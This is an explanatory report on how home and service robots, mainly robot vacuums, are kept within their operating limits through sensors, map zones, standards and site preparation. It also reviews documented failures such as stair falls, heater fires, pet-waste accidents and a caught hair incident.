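# How deployed home and service robots are kept within limits, and where those limits have failed

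## What an operating envelope is and where it can be found

Home and service robots move about by themselves and do practical work near people. They include robot vacuums, robotic lawnmowers, delivery carts in hospitals and hotels, sidewalk delivery robots, and robots that carry goods around warehouses. A robot's operating envelope is the combination of places, conditions, speeds, tasks and levels of human supervision under which it works acceptably. Every robot has one, even if nobody has written it down.

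Few of these products come with a single document that states the envelope. The limits are widely scattered, as an ordinary robot vacuum shows.

Roborock, a Chinese manufacturer, makes a vacuum-and-mop series called the Saros 20 Neo. Some of its limits are in the hardware. Cliff sensors on the underside detect drops, a bumper registers contact, and other sensors detect walls, carpet and obstacles. The robot will not start cleaning if its battery is too low. The owner can set other limits in a phone app, which has a child lock, carpet settings, and a do-not-disturb period that runs from 22:00 to 08:00 unless the owner moves or cancels it. The robot weighs a few kilograms, which also limits the damage a collision can do.

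The rest of the operating envelope is in the manual, where Roborock restricts the robot to indoor use, at altitudes below 5,000 metres, on floors free of standing water. The owner must clear away cords, nails and glass, and must not run the robot in a room where an infant or child is sleeping. On the first run, the owner should follow the robot along its whole route and watch for problems, in effect carrying out a site test.

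Several of these limits overlap. Although the robot has cliff sensors, Roborock also asks for a physical barrier around any raised area, and warns that shoes or mats left near stairs may cause the sensors to malfunction and the robot to fall. The *Roomba Plus 400 Series Combo Robot + AutoWash Dock Owner's Guide*, from the American maker iRobot, similarly tells the owner to place the charging dock at least 1.5 metres from stairs. Setting up that robot requires an app and a Wi-Fi connection, and its safety information is in a separate booklet. A household would have to combine all these sources to get its vacuum's full envelope, and they would still omit any limits the maker had not thought of.

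### The written version: the operational design domain

Developers of self-driving vehicles have gone further than anyone else in writing the envelope down. They call the written version the operational design domain, or ODD. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, uses the definition from SAE J3016, the motor industry's vocabulary for automated driving, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a vehicle or driving feature. An ODD can restrict weather, geography and time of day, and require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent.

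The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has turned this into a checklist. In its standard ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sorts the conditions under three headings:

- scenery, meaning the fixed surroundings: zones, the type, shape and surface of the drivable area, junctions, and temporary structures;
- environmental conditions: temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, and also data connectivity;
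- dynamic elements: the other road users, and the vehicle itself, where a maximum speed would belong.

An ODD in this format consists of statements that include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another. For example, an ODD might include residential streets, exclude snowfall, and allow roundabouts only in daylight. The boundaries have to be objective, so that two readers would agree whether a given street on a given evening falls inside them. The standard is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves within limits (levels 3 and 4 on the SAE scale). A level 5 vehicle could by definition drive anywhere, so its ODD would be unlimited.

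Hawkins traces the limits to two sources. The vehicle may not perceive well enough, as when low sun blinds a camera, or it may not act reliably, as when ice lengthens its stopping distance. Once developers have stated the limits, they must show that the vehicle operates safely inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

A safe state is the condition a machine enters when something goes wrong. For most robots, this means being stationary, with power cut to any part that could hurt someone. A car may instead hand control back to a driver or carry out what ISO calls a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Stopping works well for a small robot vacuum, which poses little danger when still, but much less well for a delivery robot halfway across a road.

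ISO calls the real conditions where a vehicle will be deployed its target operational domain, and accepts that in practice no ODD will cover all of them. Its remedy is a clear boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it. For a robot vacuum, the target domain is the home of everyone who buys one. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about more ambitious robots. It includes a table of conditions that a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog should be able to handle, but concedes that handling all of them would not guarantee safety in every possible home.

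So a written ODD is never complete. It is still more useful than an implicit envelope, because a tester can design trials just inside and just outside the boundary, an engineer can program a check for each condition, and a city or an insurer can compare the document with an actual street. People tend to discover the boundary of an implicit envelope only after the robot has crossed it. Hawkins adds that if a condition is missing from the ODD, people may leave it out of the safety work entirely and later encounter it as a hazard nobody anticipated. But very detailed ODDs become too large to work with. Writing a limit down also doesn't enforce it, and ISO left requirements for monitoring the conditions outside the scope of ISO 34503.

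Makers of ordinary machines have something close to an ODD. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, a designer begins the risk assessment by determining the "limits of machinery". A draft revision (ISO, 2025) divides these into use limits (who will operate the machine, with what training, and who else may be nearby, including children), space limits, time limits (such as the lifetime of parts), and other limits (such as temperature, wet or dry surroundings, and required cleanliness). The draft also covers any limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of training data. The designer must document the assessment, but the manufacturer ordinarily keeps that document on file and gives the customer only the manual.

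### Service robots, intended use and misuse

In everyday usage, a service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial automation. The current ISO definition is slightly wider. It covers any robot that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, and no longer excludes factories and warehouses, according to *World Robotics* (2025), the annual survey by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. IFR therefore counts the wheeled mobile robots in warehouses as service robots, but counts a robot arm mounted on top of one as an industrial robot.

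IFR also separates consumer robots, which anyone can set up and operate safely without training, from professional ones, which need a trained operator. Training is therefore one of the conditions in the operating envelope. Under IFR's classes for delivery and transport robots, only people trained to share the space with the robot may cross its path in a non-public environment, but nobody can impose that condition in a living room or on a pavement.

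The manufacturer has to plan for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The current edition of ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) defines intended use as use in accordance with the information supplied with the machine. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A toddler sitting on a robot vacuum is a fair example, and Roborock evidently predicted it, since the manual forbids sitting or standing on the robot.

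In their guidance for people who write European standards, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, CEN and CENELEC (2021) count labels, product markings and sales material, as well as the manual, as texts that define a product's intended use. An advertisement that shows a robot working around a sleeping baby could therefore widen the intended use beyond what the manual allows. The two bodies place abuse outside the manufacturer's usual responsibility, and define it as use that no one could reasonably anticipate or that the user knows to be unlawful. They also concede that, for products of this kind, a manufacturer can set limits for conditions such as temperature and humidity but may have no means of checking whether they are met where the product is used.

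### What conformity with a safety standard shows

A product safety standard is a published set of requirements, usually with tests, that experts agree on for a type of product or hazard. European Union law states the essential health and safety requirements for machinery, and harmonised European standards supply most of the technical detail, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. ISO 12100 gives principles for all machines, other standards deal with a single safeguard such as an interlock, and the most specific ones deal with one kind of machine and take precedence where they differ from the general ones.

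The draft second edition of ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots, does not cover most of the robots people actually meet. ISO (2024) leaves out cleaning robots, lawnmowers, driverless industrial trucks and autonomous cargo transporters, all of which have their own standards. It also leaves out anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. The draft has a section on robots that use lifts, which is relevant to hotels and hospitals, but no requirements for robots in road traffic. By mid-2026 the new edition had reached the final approval stage. The revision of ISO 12100 was less advanced, and ISO (2026) had a draft open for public comment until 14 September.

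Conformity shows only that a design meets the listed requirements, for the hazards the committee considered, when people use the product as intended or misuse it in ways the committee foresaw. It does not show that the robot does its job well or that it is safe in a particular kitchen or hospital ward. Some risk always remains. ISO's 2025 draft describes tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. It also warns designers not to infer low risk from a short accident record, which is relevant to products this new.

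Safety rules and standards cover animals and belongings less consistently than people. The recitals of the European Union's machinery regulation mention protecting domestic animals and property "where appropriate", along with people. ISO 12100 leaves both out, although ISO notes that the same assessment method would work for them. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* describes ISO 13482 as covering animals and property where relevant, but the scope of the standard's 2024 draft is primarily human safety. A robot can therefore conform fully to a standard while its effects on animals and belongings remain largely untested.

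### Five carriers of limits

If no single document defines the operating envelope, something else has to keep the robot within it. Products on sale today do this in five ways, and most robots depend on two or three of them.

Sensors and boundaries on the machine are the most direct way to enforce an operating envelope. Examples include cliff sensors and geofences (boundaries stored as map coordinates that software enforces). They act immediately and need no one's attention, but they respond only to what the sensor can detect or the map contains.

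Before a robot moves, someone prepares the site by clearing the floor, putting a gate across the stairs, marking out a route or training the staff who will walk beside the robot. Much of the reliability that people credit to the robot may come from this preparation, and it can be lost when somebody parks a trolley in the corridor.

Public authorities set a third group of limits, mainly for robots on public ground, where a permit may specify which streets a robot can use, how fast it can travel or how much it can weigh. These rules bind the company that runs the robot, and they affect the robot's behavior only once the company has turned them into software or working practice.

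Some robots also rely on a person at a distance. In teleoperation, that person steers the robot's movements. In remote assistance, the person advises or approves while the robot controls its own movements. Either arrangement lets a robot work in places it could not manage alone, so its envelope then includes an alert operator and a working network connection. ISO's list of driving conditions reflects this dependence by including connectivity alongside rain and darkness.

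Finally, an operating envelope can also be set out in written instructions, which designers must turn to last, after changing the design and adding safeguards. Instructions are cheap and can cover almost anything, but as ISO points out in the 2025 draft, such measures work only if the user carries them out.

| Product | Main carriers of its limits |
|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Sensors and app settings; a tidied home; the manual |
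| Robotic lawnmower | Wire, satellite or camera boundary; sensors that stop the blade; the manual |
| Warehouse mobile robot | Laser scanners; a controlled site with trained staff |
| Hospital delivery robot | Fixed routes, lifts and ward routines; sensors |
| Hotel robot | Building layout and lifts; staff on site |
| Sidewalk delivery robot | Permits and state laws; remote operators; mapped areas |

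The table leaves out low energy because it limits only how much harm a robot causes, not what the robot does. A moving robot's energy in a collision is half its mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the mass doubles the energy and doubling the speed quadruples it. A light robot vacuum that strays into a nursery has still left its envelope, but it is unlikely to seriously injure anyone by bumping into them. Low energy in the robot's body does not protect people from its moving tools. A robot lawnmower can travel at walking pace or slower, but its spinning blade can still injure someone.

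## Bumpers, cliff sensors and no-go zones in robot vacuums

A robot vacuum has to stay off the stairs and out of any room its owner wants left alone. The oldest safeguards are a bumper and a few infrared sensors under the front edge, which detect only what is directly in front of the robot or beneath it. Many newer models also store a map of the home on which the owner can draw no-go zones.

### The bumper

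The bumper is a loose shell around the front of the robot that moves slightly inwards on contact. When an iRobot Roomba hits a chair leg, the shell retracts and triggers a mechanical sensor. HowStuffWorks' *Roomba Navigation* describes how the robot then backs up, rotates and moves forward, repeating this until it finds a clear path. Other designs detect the bumper's movement with light. Fierce Electronics' *Robot Vacuums, Thanks For Opto Onboard* describes a bumper in several sections, each with an infrared emitter pointing at a light detector. A collision pushes one section inwards, where it breaks the beam. The section that moved also indicates roughly which side of the robot hit something.

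Early robot vacuums also used collisions to navigate. *Robot obstacle detection system*, an iRobot patent by Jones with a priority date of January 2000, describes a robot with two modes of movement. In random bounce mode, it drives straight until it hits something, turns away at random, and drives straight again. In wall-following mode, it traces the edge of the room for a while, because dirt collects there. Neither mode needs a map.

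Jones acknowledges that some robots could already "see" and "feel" their surroundings to some extent, but considers them too complex and expensive for the consumer market and says they use too much power. Jones also rejects sonar as too expensive and complex, and calls touch sensors inefficient. Jones therefore argues for adding cheap infrared sensors to a robot that bumps into things, rather than relying on the bumper alone. The patent gives no prices, and a patent applicant has an interest in making the alternatives look bad. Still, the reasoning is plausible for a small battery-powered appliance, since a light robot can hit a skirting board many times a day without doing much harm.

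A bumper detects an object only on contact, and only if the object pushes back hard enough. A curtain may give way, and pet waste and loose cords barely resist. Repeated contact also leaves marks. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021), a study of 24 Danish households, describes one that had designed custom feet for its speakers to stop the robot from scratching them.

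Current models are designed to detect objects before hitting them. The Saros 20 Neo has wall and obstacle sensors for this purpose. The older Roborock S6 MaxV, which Schneiders and colleagues lent to three of the households, has a camera that can stream video to a phone. *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* (Lanctot, 2025), from the product-testing site RTINGS, scores robots on how often they avoid obstacles and how often a person has to step in, and reports that the robots keep improving. The bumper is still there to detect whatever the other sensors miss.

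### The cliff sensor

A cliff sensor checks that there is still floor under the robot. This lets it detect the top of a staircase, where a bumper is useless because there is nothing to hit.

An emitter on the underside of the robot shines a narrow infrared beam at the floor, and a receiver beside it points at the same spot from a different angle. When the floor is at its normal distance, the beam lands where the receiver is pointing, so plenty of light comes back. If the floor drops away, the lit patch and the patch in the receiver's view move apart, the returned light falls below a preset threshold, and the robot turns away. In one geometry Jones gives, the two patches overlap completely when the sensor is 0.85 inches (22 mm) above the surface and not at all at 1.3 inches (33 mm).

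This steep fall is the main idea in the patent. The returned light depends on the floor's colour as well as its distance, so a pale floor far below could look the same as a dark one close by to a sensor that measured only brightness. Narrowing the overlap makes the reading depend much more on distance than on colour. Jones also sets the emitter and receiver at equal angles so that the sensor works on both shiny and matt floors. The circuit pulses the beam several thousand times a second, and the receiver responds only to light pulsing at that rate, to prevent interference from sunlight, fluorescent lamps and television remotes.

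One robot in the patent is 12 inches (30 cm) across and has four of these sensors. It takes avoiding action if any one of them stops detecting the floor. Because missing light is the signal to stop, many faults also make the robot stop, including a dead emitter, which has the same effect on the circuit as a staircase.

Jones cites a specification that requires the robot to cross any rise or drop of less than ⅝ inch (16 mm), such as an extension cord, the edge of a rug or the threshold between two rooms. The robot is therefore designed to drive down a shallow step, even if the owner would rather it stayed on the upper level.

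### Dark floors and hidden drops

Jones sets the threshold low enough for the sensor to detect the darkest available floor material. That works only if the designers tested a floor at least as dark as the customer's. A simple model shows what happens otherwise, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real product.

Let *R* be the share of infrared light that a floor reflects, and *d* the extra depth of the floor in millimetres. Suppose the signal is

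*S* = *R* × (1 − *d*/16)

for depths up to 16 mm, and zero beyond that. The robot turns away when *S* falls below the threshold. The table gives the depth at which this happens on three floors, for two choices of threshold.

| Floor (illustrative) | *R* | Turns away at, threshold 0.10 | Turns away at, threshold 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White tile | 0.80 | 14 mm | 15.4 mm |
| Oak boards | 0.40 | 12 mm | 14.8 mm |
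| Black carpet | 0.04 | 0 mm (refuses level carpet) | 4 mm |

With the threshold at 0.10, white tile reflects twice as much light as oak but delays the robot's reaction by only 2 mm. This matches Jones's statement that highly reflective floors delay detection only slightly. Black carpet returns only 0.04 even when level, so the robot will not drive on it. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 lets the robot cross the carpet, although a 4 mm dip will still turn it back.

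However, the lower threshold leaves less margin for stray light. If dirt on the sensor's window scatters some of the beam back into the receiver and adds 0.05 to every reading, the sensor reads 0.05 over a staircase instead of zero. A robot with a threshold of 0.10 still turns away, but one with a threshold of 0.03 drives over the edge. No fixed threshold lets the robot cross the black carpet when the window is clean and also detect the stairs when the window is dirty.

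Pulsing the beam helps with sunlight but not with dirt, because light scattered by dirt pulses at the same rate as the beam. Without pulsing, bright sun could add to the reading and hide a drop, as dirt does. In a pulsed sensor, very strong light is more likely to overwhelm the receiver and stop the robot when there is no drop.

Dark carpets trigger a robot vacuum's cliff sensors in the same way as a drop, according to Roborock's support page *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* Roborock doesn't let owners switch the sensors off, because most homes need them. Gaps in the floor can also trigger them. In *Dyson360Nav Drop Sensors Error on victorian floor boards*, a post on Dyson's customer forum, an owner reports that small cracks between old floorboards made the robot stop and start several times, then stop altogether with a drop-sensor error.

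The support advice from Tapo, a TP-Link brand, is more worrying. Tapo warns that the cliff sensor "cannot detect on black floors" and treats this as a fall risk. It doesn't explain why, and in Jones's design a black floor should make the robot stop too often, not too rarely. Tapo may have set a low threshold, as in the example above, so that weak signals from dark floors don't stop the robot from cleaning them. But a customer wrote in January 2026, in the TP-Link forum thread *Tapo RV30 Max Plus not vacuuming carpet*, that several people had cliff-sensor trouble on black and high-contrast carpets, which sounds like the ordinary false alarm.

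Tapo gives owners a way to test the cliff sensor. They wipe it with a damp cloth, turn the robot upside down and press Start. The wheels should spin briefly and then stop, and an alarm should sound. The test shows that the robot stops when it detects no floor, but not how it will behave on a particular carpet.

False alarms can lead owners to disable a robot's cliff sensors, which leaves it unprotected at stairs. In *Vacuum cliff sensor bypass*, a discussion on the forum of the smart-home company Wyze, one user had physically disabled the sensors on an old Roomba because it kept stopping at a dark floor and heater grates. The user wanted a software switch to turn cliff sensors off. Others suggested a way to mark a patch on the map as safe floor, which would keep the sensors working at the stairs. These are individual complaints, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

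Better hardware could reduce the conflict. An iRobot patent application filed in 2013 by Shamlian, Duffley and Romanov describes a sensor with three optical elements instead of two. This creates two overlap zones, which detect the floor within two different distances. In principle, comparing the two signals can distinguish a dark floor from a distant one, because a dark floor weakens both signals while a distant floor changes the balance between them.

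### Virtual walls and magnetic strips

Cliff sensors can't keep a robot out of a nursery with a level floor. The simplest solution is to shut the door. One participant in the Danish study shut the bathroom door because the robot could get in but not out again.

An owner can close off an opening that has no door with an infrared beacon, often sold as a virtual wall. This small battery-powered unit stands beside the opening and sends a coded beam across it. When a receiver on top of the robot detects the code, the robot turns away as if it had hit something. A magnetic strip on the floor does the same job. A sensor on the robot's underside detects the strip's magnetic field as the robot reaches it.

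Beacons and strips stop the robot by providing a signal, so their failures are more dangerous than those of a cliff sensor, which stops the robot when a signal disappears. If the beacon's battery runs out or someone puts a box in front of it, the robot no longer detects the boundary and drives through. A strip needs no battery, but it has to stay where the owner laid it, and it works only on robots with a magnetic sensor. The advantage of both is that the boundary is physically in the doorway, so the robot can stop there without tracking its position in the house.

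### Zones drawn on a map

A no-go zone exists only on the robot's map. The robot first drives around the home and builds a floor plan. Some models use lidar, a rotating laser that measures the distance to walls and furniture. Others use a camera to track fixed features such as door frames. Software combines these measurements with wheel rotation to estimate where the robot is, which is called localisation. The owner then draws a line or rectangle in the phone app, and the route planner treats it as solid.

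The zone is therefore only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position. In another illustrative case, the robot has the right starting point but misjudges its direction by 5 degrees. At a staircase 4 metres away, the zone shifts sideways by 4 × sin 5°, or about 35 cm. If the owner left a 20 cm margin around the top step, part of the edge is unprotected. An error like this can occur when the wheels slip on a rug or when someone picks the robot up and puts it down facing another way. The robot can usually correct itself by matching the walls around it to the map, but this is harder if someone has moved the furniture.

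Many robots use the charging dock as their known starting point. If someone moves the dock to another wall, the robot may misjudge its position when it starts its next run. It may then recognise the room and correct its position, or it may stop using the old map and start a new one, which won't include the owner's no-go zones.

Carrying the robot upstairs causes the same problem, with the added risk of a fall. A model that stores several maps may recognise the upper floor and load the right one, or the owner may have to select it. If the robot has never mapped that floor, it has no zone at the top of the stairs. If the two floors have similar layouts, the software could choose the wrong map and apply the downstairs zones upstairs. In either case, the cliff sensor is the only part of the robot that can prevent a fall. A black carpet on the landing would then be a particular problem for a robot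 with a sensor like Tapo's.

Schneiders and colleagues found that some households carried their robot vacuums to places the robots could not reach by themselves. The homes in the study had up to three levels. Several households had also removed the thresholds between rooms so that the robot could travel freely. This removed a physical barrier, so keeping the robot in bounds depended more on doors and software. The researchers recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, so the participants were probably more willing than most people to alter their homes to suit a robot vacuum.

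A no-go zone also can't protect the robot while it is making the map, so Tapo advises owners with black floors to block the stairs with something solid, let the robot build its map, and only then set the zones.

Some products also depend on the manufacturer's servers. If the robot keeps its own copy of the map, existing no-go zones can still work during an outage, although the owner may be unable to change them. If the map is stored only on the server, the zones could become unavailable. The owner is unlikely to know where the map is stored until the connection fails.

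### What the standards require

The main safety standard for vacuum cleaners is IEC 60335-2-2, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A 2006 amendment extended it to robots. According to the catalogue summary of IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), a robot had to stop moving if its hazardous parts lost contact with the floor, and needed protection against falling from edges such as stairs. The amendment also called for instructions on preparing the room. IEC has since withdrawn the amendment and issued several new editions of the standard.

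IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2019) defines a robot vacuum as a cleaner that works without human control only within a defined perimeter, a pre-programmed area or an area that the appliance itself controls. Robots confined by a beacon, a zone on a map or the walls they randomly bounce between could all meet this definition. In tests under normal operation, the robot runs on a specified carpet inside a frame 1.5 metres square. This is a sensible way to make electrical and heating measurements repeatable, but the robot has little use for its map in such a small area.

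The current edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2026), took effect in July 2026. Its significant changes include an overload test for the brush and drive motors of robot vacuums and clearer requirements for remote operation and docking stations. Stairs and map zones are not on the list of significant changes. The standard still generally does not cover children playing with the appliance.

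A separate performance standard, IEC/ASTM 62885-7, addresses navigation. According to iTeh Standards' *Surface cleaning appliances*, it includes methods for testing how well a robot crosses thresholds and gaps, gets past obstacles and covers a complex room. But IEC (2020) limits the standard to measuring performance, with no safety requirements and no minimum score, so a robot that navigates badly in the tests can still be sold.

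## Pet waste, cords, hair and sleeping people around robot vacuums

A robot vacuum's bumper detects objects firm enough to press it in, and its cliff sensor detects drops in the floor. Much of what people leave on the floor triggers neither sensor. The robot may keep its brush turning as it drives over a charging cable, a sock, dog feces or the hair of someone asleep on a rug.

Cords are so low that a robot like the one in Jones's patent is meant to drive over them, but its brush can pick them up. Flat socks cause the same problem, and Lanctot notes that upright carpet fibres around a sock may make it harder to detect, even for robots with better sensors.

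Other objects are tall enough to touch the bumper but slide away before triggering it. Suppose a bumper needs a push of 3 newtons, and the coefficient of friction between an object and a smooth floor is 0.2. Friction then resists the push with about 2 newtons per kilogram of the object's mass, so the robot would push anything lighter than about 1.5 kg along the floor without triggering the bumper.

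That matters most when the object is hot. Tokyo Fire Department's *電気ストーブ × ロボット掃除機の火災にご注意！* (2019), a warning about electric heaters, describes two fires in flats. In December 2018, a heater stood 50 cm from a sofa in an upstairs living room while a robot vacuum was running. The resident heard the fire alarm from downstairs and found the heater touching the sofa, which was on fire. In February 2019, a robot was set to run on a timer while the resident was out, and a heater under a desk moved and started a fire that burned 20 square metres. Nobody was hurt in either fire.

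Investigators then put a heater on a wooden floor with a robot from the same manufacturer. The robot pushed the heater and sometimes turned it, which could set fire to things that had been beside or behind the heater. The robot also caught the power cord and dragged the heater by it. The department advises owners to unplug heaters before an automatic run.

### Pet waste

ABC11's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016) describes the best-known pet-waste accident, which happened in Little Rock, Arkansas. Jesse Newton's puppy defecated in the living room after the family went to bed. The family's Roomba began its scheduled run at 1:30 a.m., drove through the mess and left a 25-foot (7.6-metre) trail. Newton discovered it when his four-year-old son woke at 3 a.m. People shared Newton's Facebook post about the accident more than 200,000 times, NBC New York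 reported.

Other owners have had the same problem with pet waste. An iRobot spokesperson told the Guardian, "Quite honestly, we see this a lot," as quoted in Jezebel's *Beware the Foul, Home-Trashing Alliance of Roomba and Pet Poop*. It had happened to one owner between five and ten times in two years, according to Gizmodo Australia. iRobot's advice at the time was to avoid scheduling runs in homes with dogs that might make such a mess. Following that advice removes much of the reason for owning a robot vacuum, but it was sound, because a family can clear the floor at bedtime and a dog can still soil it before a 1:30 a.m. run.

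A catalogue of robots' unwanted side effects, hosted by Oregon State University, lists accidents of this kind from 2016 and 2019. It records under "task completion" that the robot finished its assigned cleaning cycle, meaning that it had covered the floor.

### Hair and people on the floor

In early 2015, a robot vacuum sucked up the hair of a 52-year-old woman who was napping on the floor of her home in Changwon, South Korea. She had started the robot herself. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) quotes her as saying that she looked for the power switch but the machine kept running. She called emergency services, and four firefighters came to free her. She lost some hair but was not seriously hurt.

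The date of the accident and the make of the robot are uncertain. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) gives the date as 3 January, while CBS News says the accident happened "last week" and, in a caption, dates the fire station's photograph 3 February. February is more likely, since the international reports appeared around 10 February. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) originally called the robot a Roomba, but Crowe later added an update in which iRobot said it was not one of its models. The Oregon State catalogue still calls it a Roomba.

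A robot vacuum's brush is designed to pick up hair, and its bumper and cliff sensors can't detect whether that hair is attached to a person. The design assumes that people are standing or on furniture while the robot runs. That assumption is a poor one in South Korea, where many people rest on the floor and, according to CBS News, Western beds became widely available only in the 1990s. Roborock's warning about sleeping infants and children would not have covered the woman in this case, who was an adult.

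Crowe reports that the robot ran for more than a minute after catching the woman's hair. A quicker stop would have spared her some pain but would not have released her, so switching off does not really make a robot safe when someone's hair is wound around its brush. One of the firefighters said so much hair had gone in that they could not take the machine apart without proper equipment.

### What owners complain about

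News stories show that an accident can happen, but not how common it is. *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures* (2022) is the largest study of ordinary complaints. Honig, Bartal and colleagues collected Amazon reviews between November 2018 and April 2020 and read 10,072 of them by hand. Of these, 8,306 were about robot vacuums, 1,357 about pool cleaners, 329 about grill cleaners and 80 about lawnmowers. Two people independently labelled each failure, and a third settled disagreements.

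The study found 119 recurring failures and grouped them into twelve types. The most common were task completion, robustness and resilience, and user effort. The others were incompatibility with the surroundings, design, the method of completing the task, market value, safety, charging and battery, user confusion, service quality, and connection and updates. About 45% of all reviews described at least one failure, as did 43% of the robot-vacuum reviews and even 24% of five-star reviews.

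The researchers also sorted failures into three broader categories, which could overlap. Among reviews that mentioned a failure, 74% described a technical one, 49% a problem in the interaction between the robot and its users or surroundings, and 37% a problem with the company's service.

To measure the effect on ratings, the researchers counted only the failures that reviewers complained about, not those mentioned in passing. Reviews with more complaints tended to have fewer stars (a rank correlation of −0.71). A statistical model that used only the failure types predicted the star rating correctly about 70% of the time. Robustness failures, such as a robot that stopped working or lost parts, lowered ratings the most. Safety failures were among those with the least effect.

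Safety failures were rare in the reviews, but they weren't necessarily minor. Most involved actual or possible property damage. The classification also splits the accidents in this section across several types. Swallowing an object counts under safety, getting stuck or spreading dirt counts under task completion, and hair tangled around the brush counts as incompatibility. The safety total therefore understates how often soft and low objects cause trouble.

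Reviews are also a biased sample. Many buyers never write a review, people with strong opinions write more often, and some reviews are fake. Reviews don't record how many hours each robot ran, so the 43% is the share of reviews that mention a failure, not a failure rate.

Some reviewers taped over their robots' cliff sensors so the robots would cross dark carpets. The robots then cleaned the carpets, but some ran into obstacles or fell down stairs. Honig and colleagues point out that an error message about a blocked sensor doesn't help an owner who blocked it on purpose. They suggest letting owners mark an area where the sensor is switched off, much as the Wyze forum users proposed.

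### Tidying for the robot

Most owners deal with cords and socks by picking them up. In the Danish study, Schneiders and colleagues found that a robot split one job into three. The first was setting up the home, the second was preparing the floor and maintaining the robot, and the third was the cleaning itself, the only one the robot did. One household began clearing the floor in every room each morning. Others clipped cables off the ground, and one fitted longer legs to a couch so the robot could get underneath.

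The robots ran far more often than people had vacuumed by hand, in some homes daily instead of weekly, so people also had to do the preparation more often. None of the participants thought the extra work outweighed the benefits, and one described the maintenance as satisfying. This is not surprising, since most of them had chosen to buy a robot. Owners were more clearly divided in an earlier analysis of 1,740 robot-vacuum reviews, which Honig and colleagues summarise. Those who described troubleshooting as a positive experience were willing to change their habits or surroundings, while those who described it as negative were not.

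Preparation works only if someone remembers to do it and nothing changes afterwards. One parent of three in the Danish study never started the robot while out, unsure whether the floor was clear. In effect, the parent had added a rule that wasn't in the app, that an adult had to be home when the robot ran. In another home, someone started the robot remotely with cables and a bag still under a desk, and it failed to clean.

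### From solid objects to trained classes

Manufacturers have tried to make robots that depend less on owners tidying up first. According to Apartment Therapy's *Good News*, iRobot first tried to detect pet waste with pressure and odour sensors. When these didn't work, it developed the Roomba j7+, which uses a camera and image recognition. The company built a library of photographs of Play-Doh imitations and real waste, some of which employees photographed at home.

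People train the recognition software by labeling example photographs, from which it learns the visual patterns that go with each label. While the robot is running, the software scores what the camera sees against each class it has learned, such as "cord" or "pet waste". If a score passes a threshold, the robot follows the rule for that class. According to Lanctot, recognizing objects rather than merely detecting them is useful because a robot should keep well away from pet waste but would leave large areas of floor dirty if it gave shoes the same clearance.

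A robot that relies on a recognition system is therefore limited by its training data. It responds to the classes in that data, whereas a bumper responds to anything solid enough, including objects that no engineer thought of. iPhone in Canada's *iRobot Launches AI-Powered Roomba j7+ Vacuum That Can Avoid Your Pet’s Poop* reported that the j7+ could avoid charging cables and pet waste when it went on sale, but not shoes or socks. A shoe is much bigger than a cable, so size can't have been the difficulty. Presumably iRobot had not finished training the software on footwear.

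Many expensive robot vacuums can detect obstacles they weren't trained to recognize because, besides a camera, they have lidar or project a pattern of infrared light to measure the shapes in front of them. These sensors help least with thin or flat objects. Cameras need light, so some robots carry lamps for cleaning in the dark.

### Independent tests

Robot vacuums vary widely in how well they avoid obstacles in tests. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* reports results from the technology site CNET's laboratory, which used six obstacles, including fake pet waste in the middle of a room and in a corner. Seven models avoided none of them, including one marketed as having "perfect obstacle avoidance". The best model avoided five of the six but had a critical failure with the fake waste.

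The review site Vacuum Wars is more favourable. In mid-2025 it gave the Roborock Saros 10R a perfect score across five scenarios, although it said most vacuums failed at least one. In 2026 it reported that the MOVA V70 Ultra Complete avoided 23 of 24 obstacles. The site links to shops that sell the products it ranks, which is a reason for some caution.

A score of 23 out of 24 is a failure rate of about 4%. If that rate held for pet waste in real homes, the owner who had five to ten accidents in two years could expect fewer than one. But 24 attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a robot that avoided only 85% of such obstacles would still score 23 or better about one time in ten, so a site that tests dozens of models will find a few that score well by luck.

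Overall scores can also hide the failure an owner cares about most. RTINGS runs each robot three times through a room containing shoes, socks, cords, a steel pet bowl and two piles of fake waste, and scores the worst run. Any contact with the waste counts against the robot, but the bonus for always avoiding it is only 4% of the score. If every object counts equally, a robot that hit both piles and avoided everything else would still score about 75%.

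### Who pays for a failure

iRobot backed the j7+ with a guarantee, the Pet Owner Official Promise. According to Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*, chief executive Colin Angle said the company was confident enough in the feature to replace any robot that failed. The current terms for Australia and New Zealand, published by iRobot, cover several newer models too, for one year if the robot is new and six months if it is refurbished.

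Those terms describe the feature's limits more precisely than the advertising does. They cover solid waste from cats and dogs, but exclude soft waste, vomit, hairballs and anything from other animals. iRobot may exclude these because the software can't recognise them, or only because the company isn't willing to pay for them. The owner must also have the avoidance feature switched on. When a claim qualifies, iRobot replaces the robot but pays nothing for carpets, floors or cleaning.

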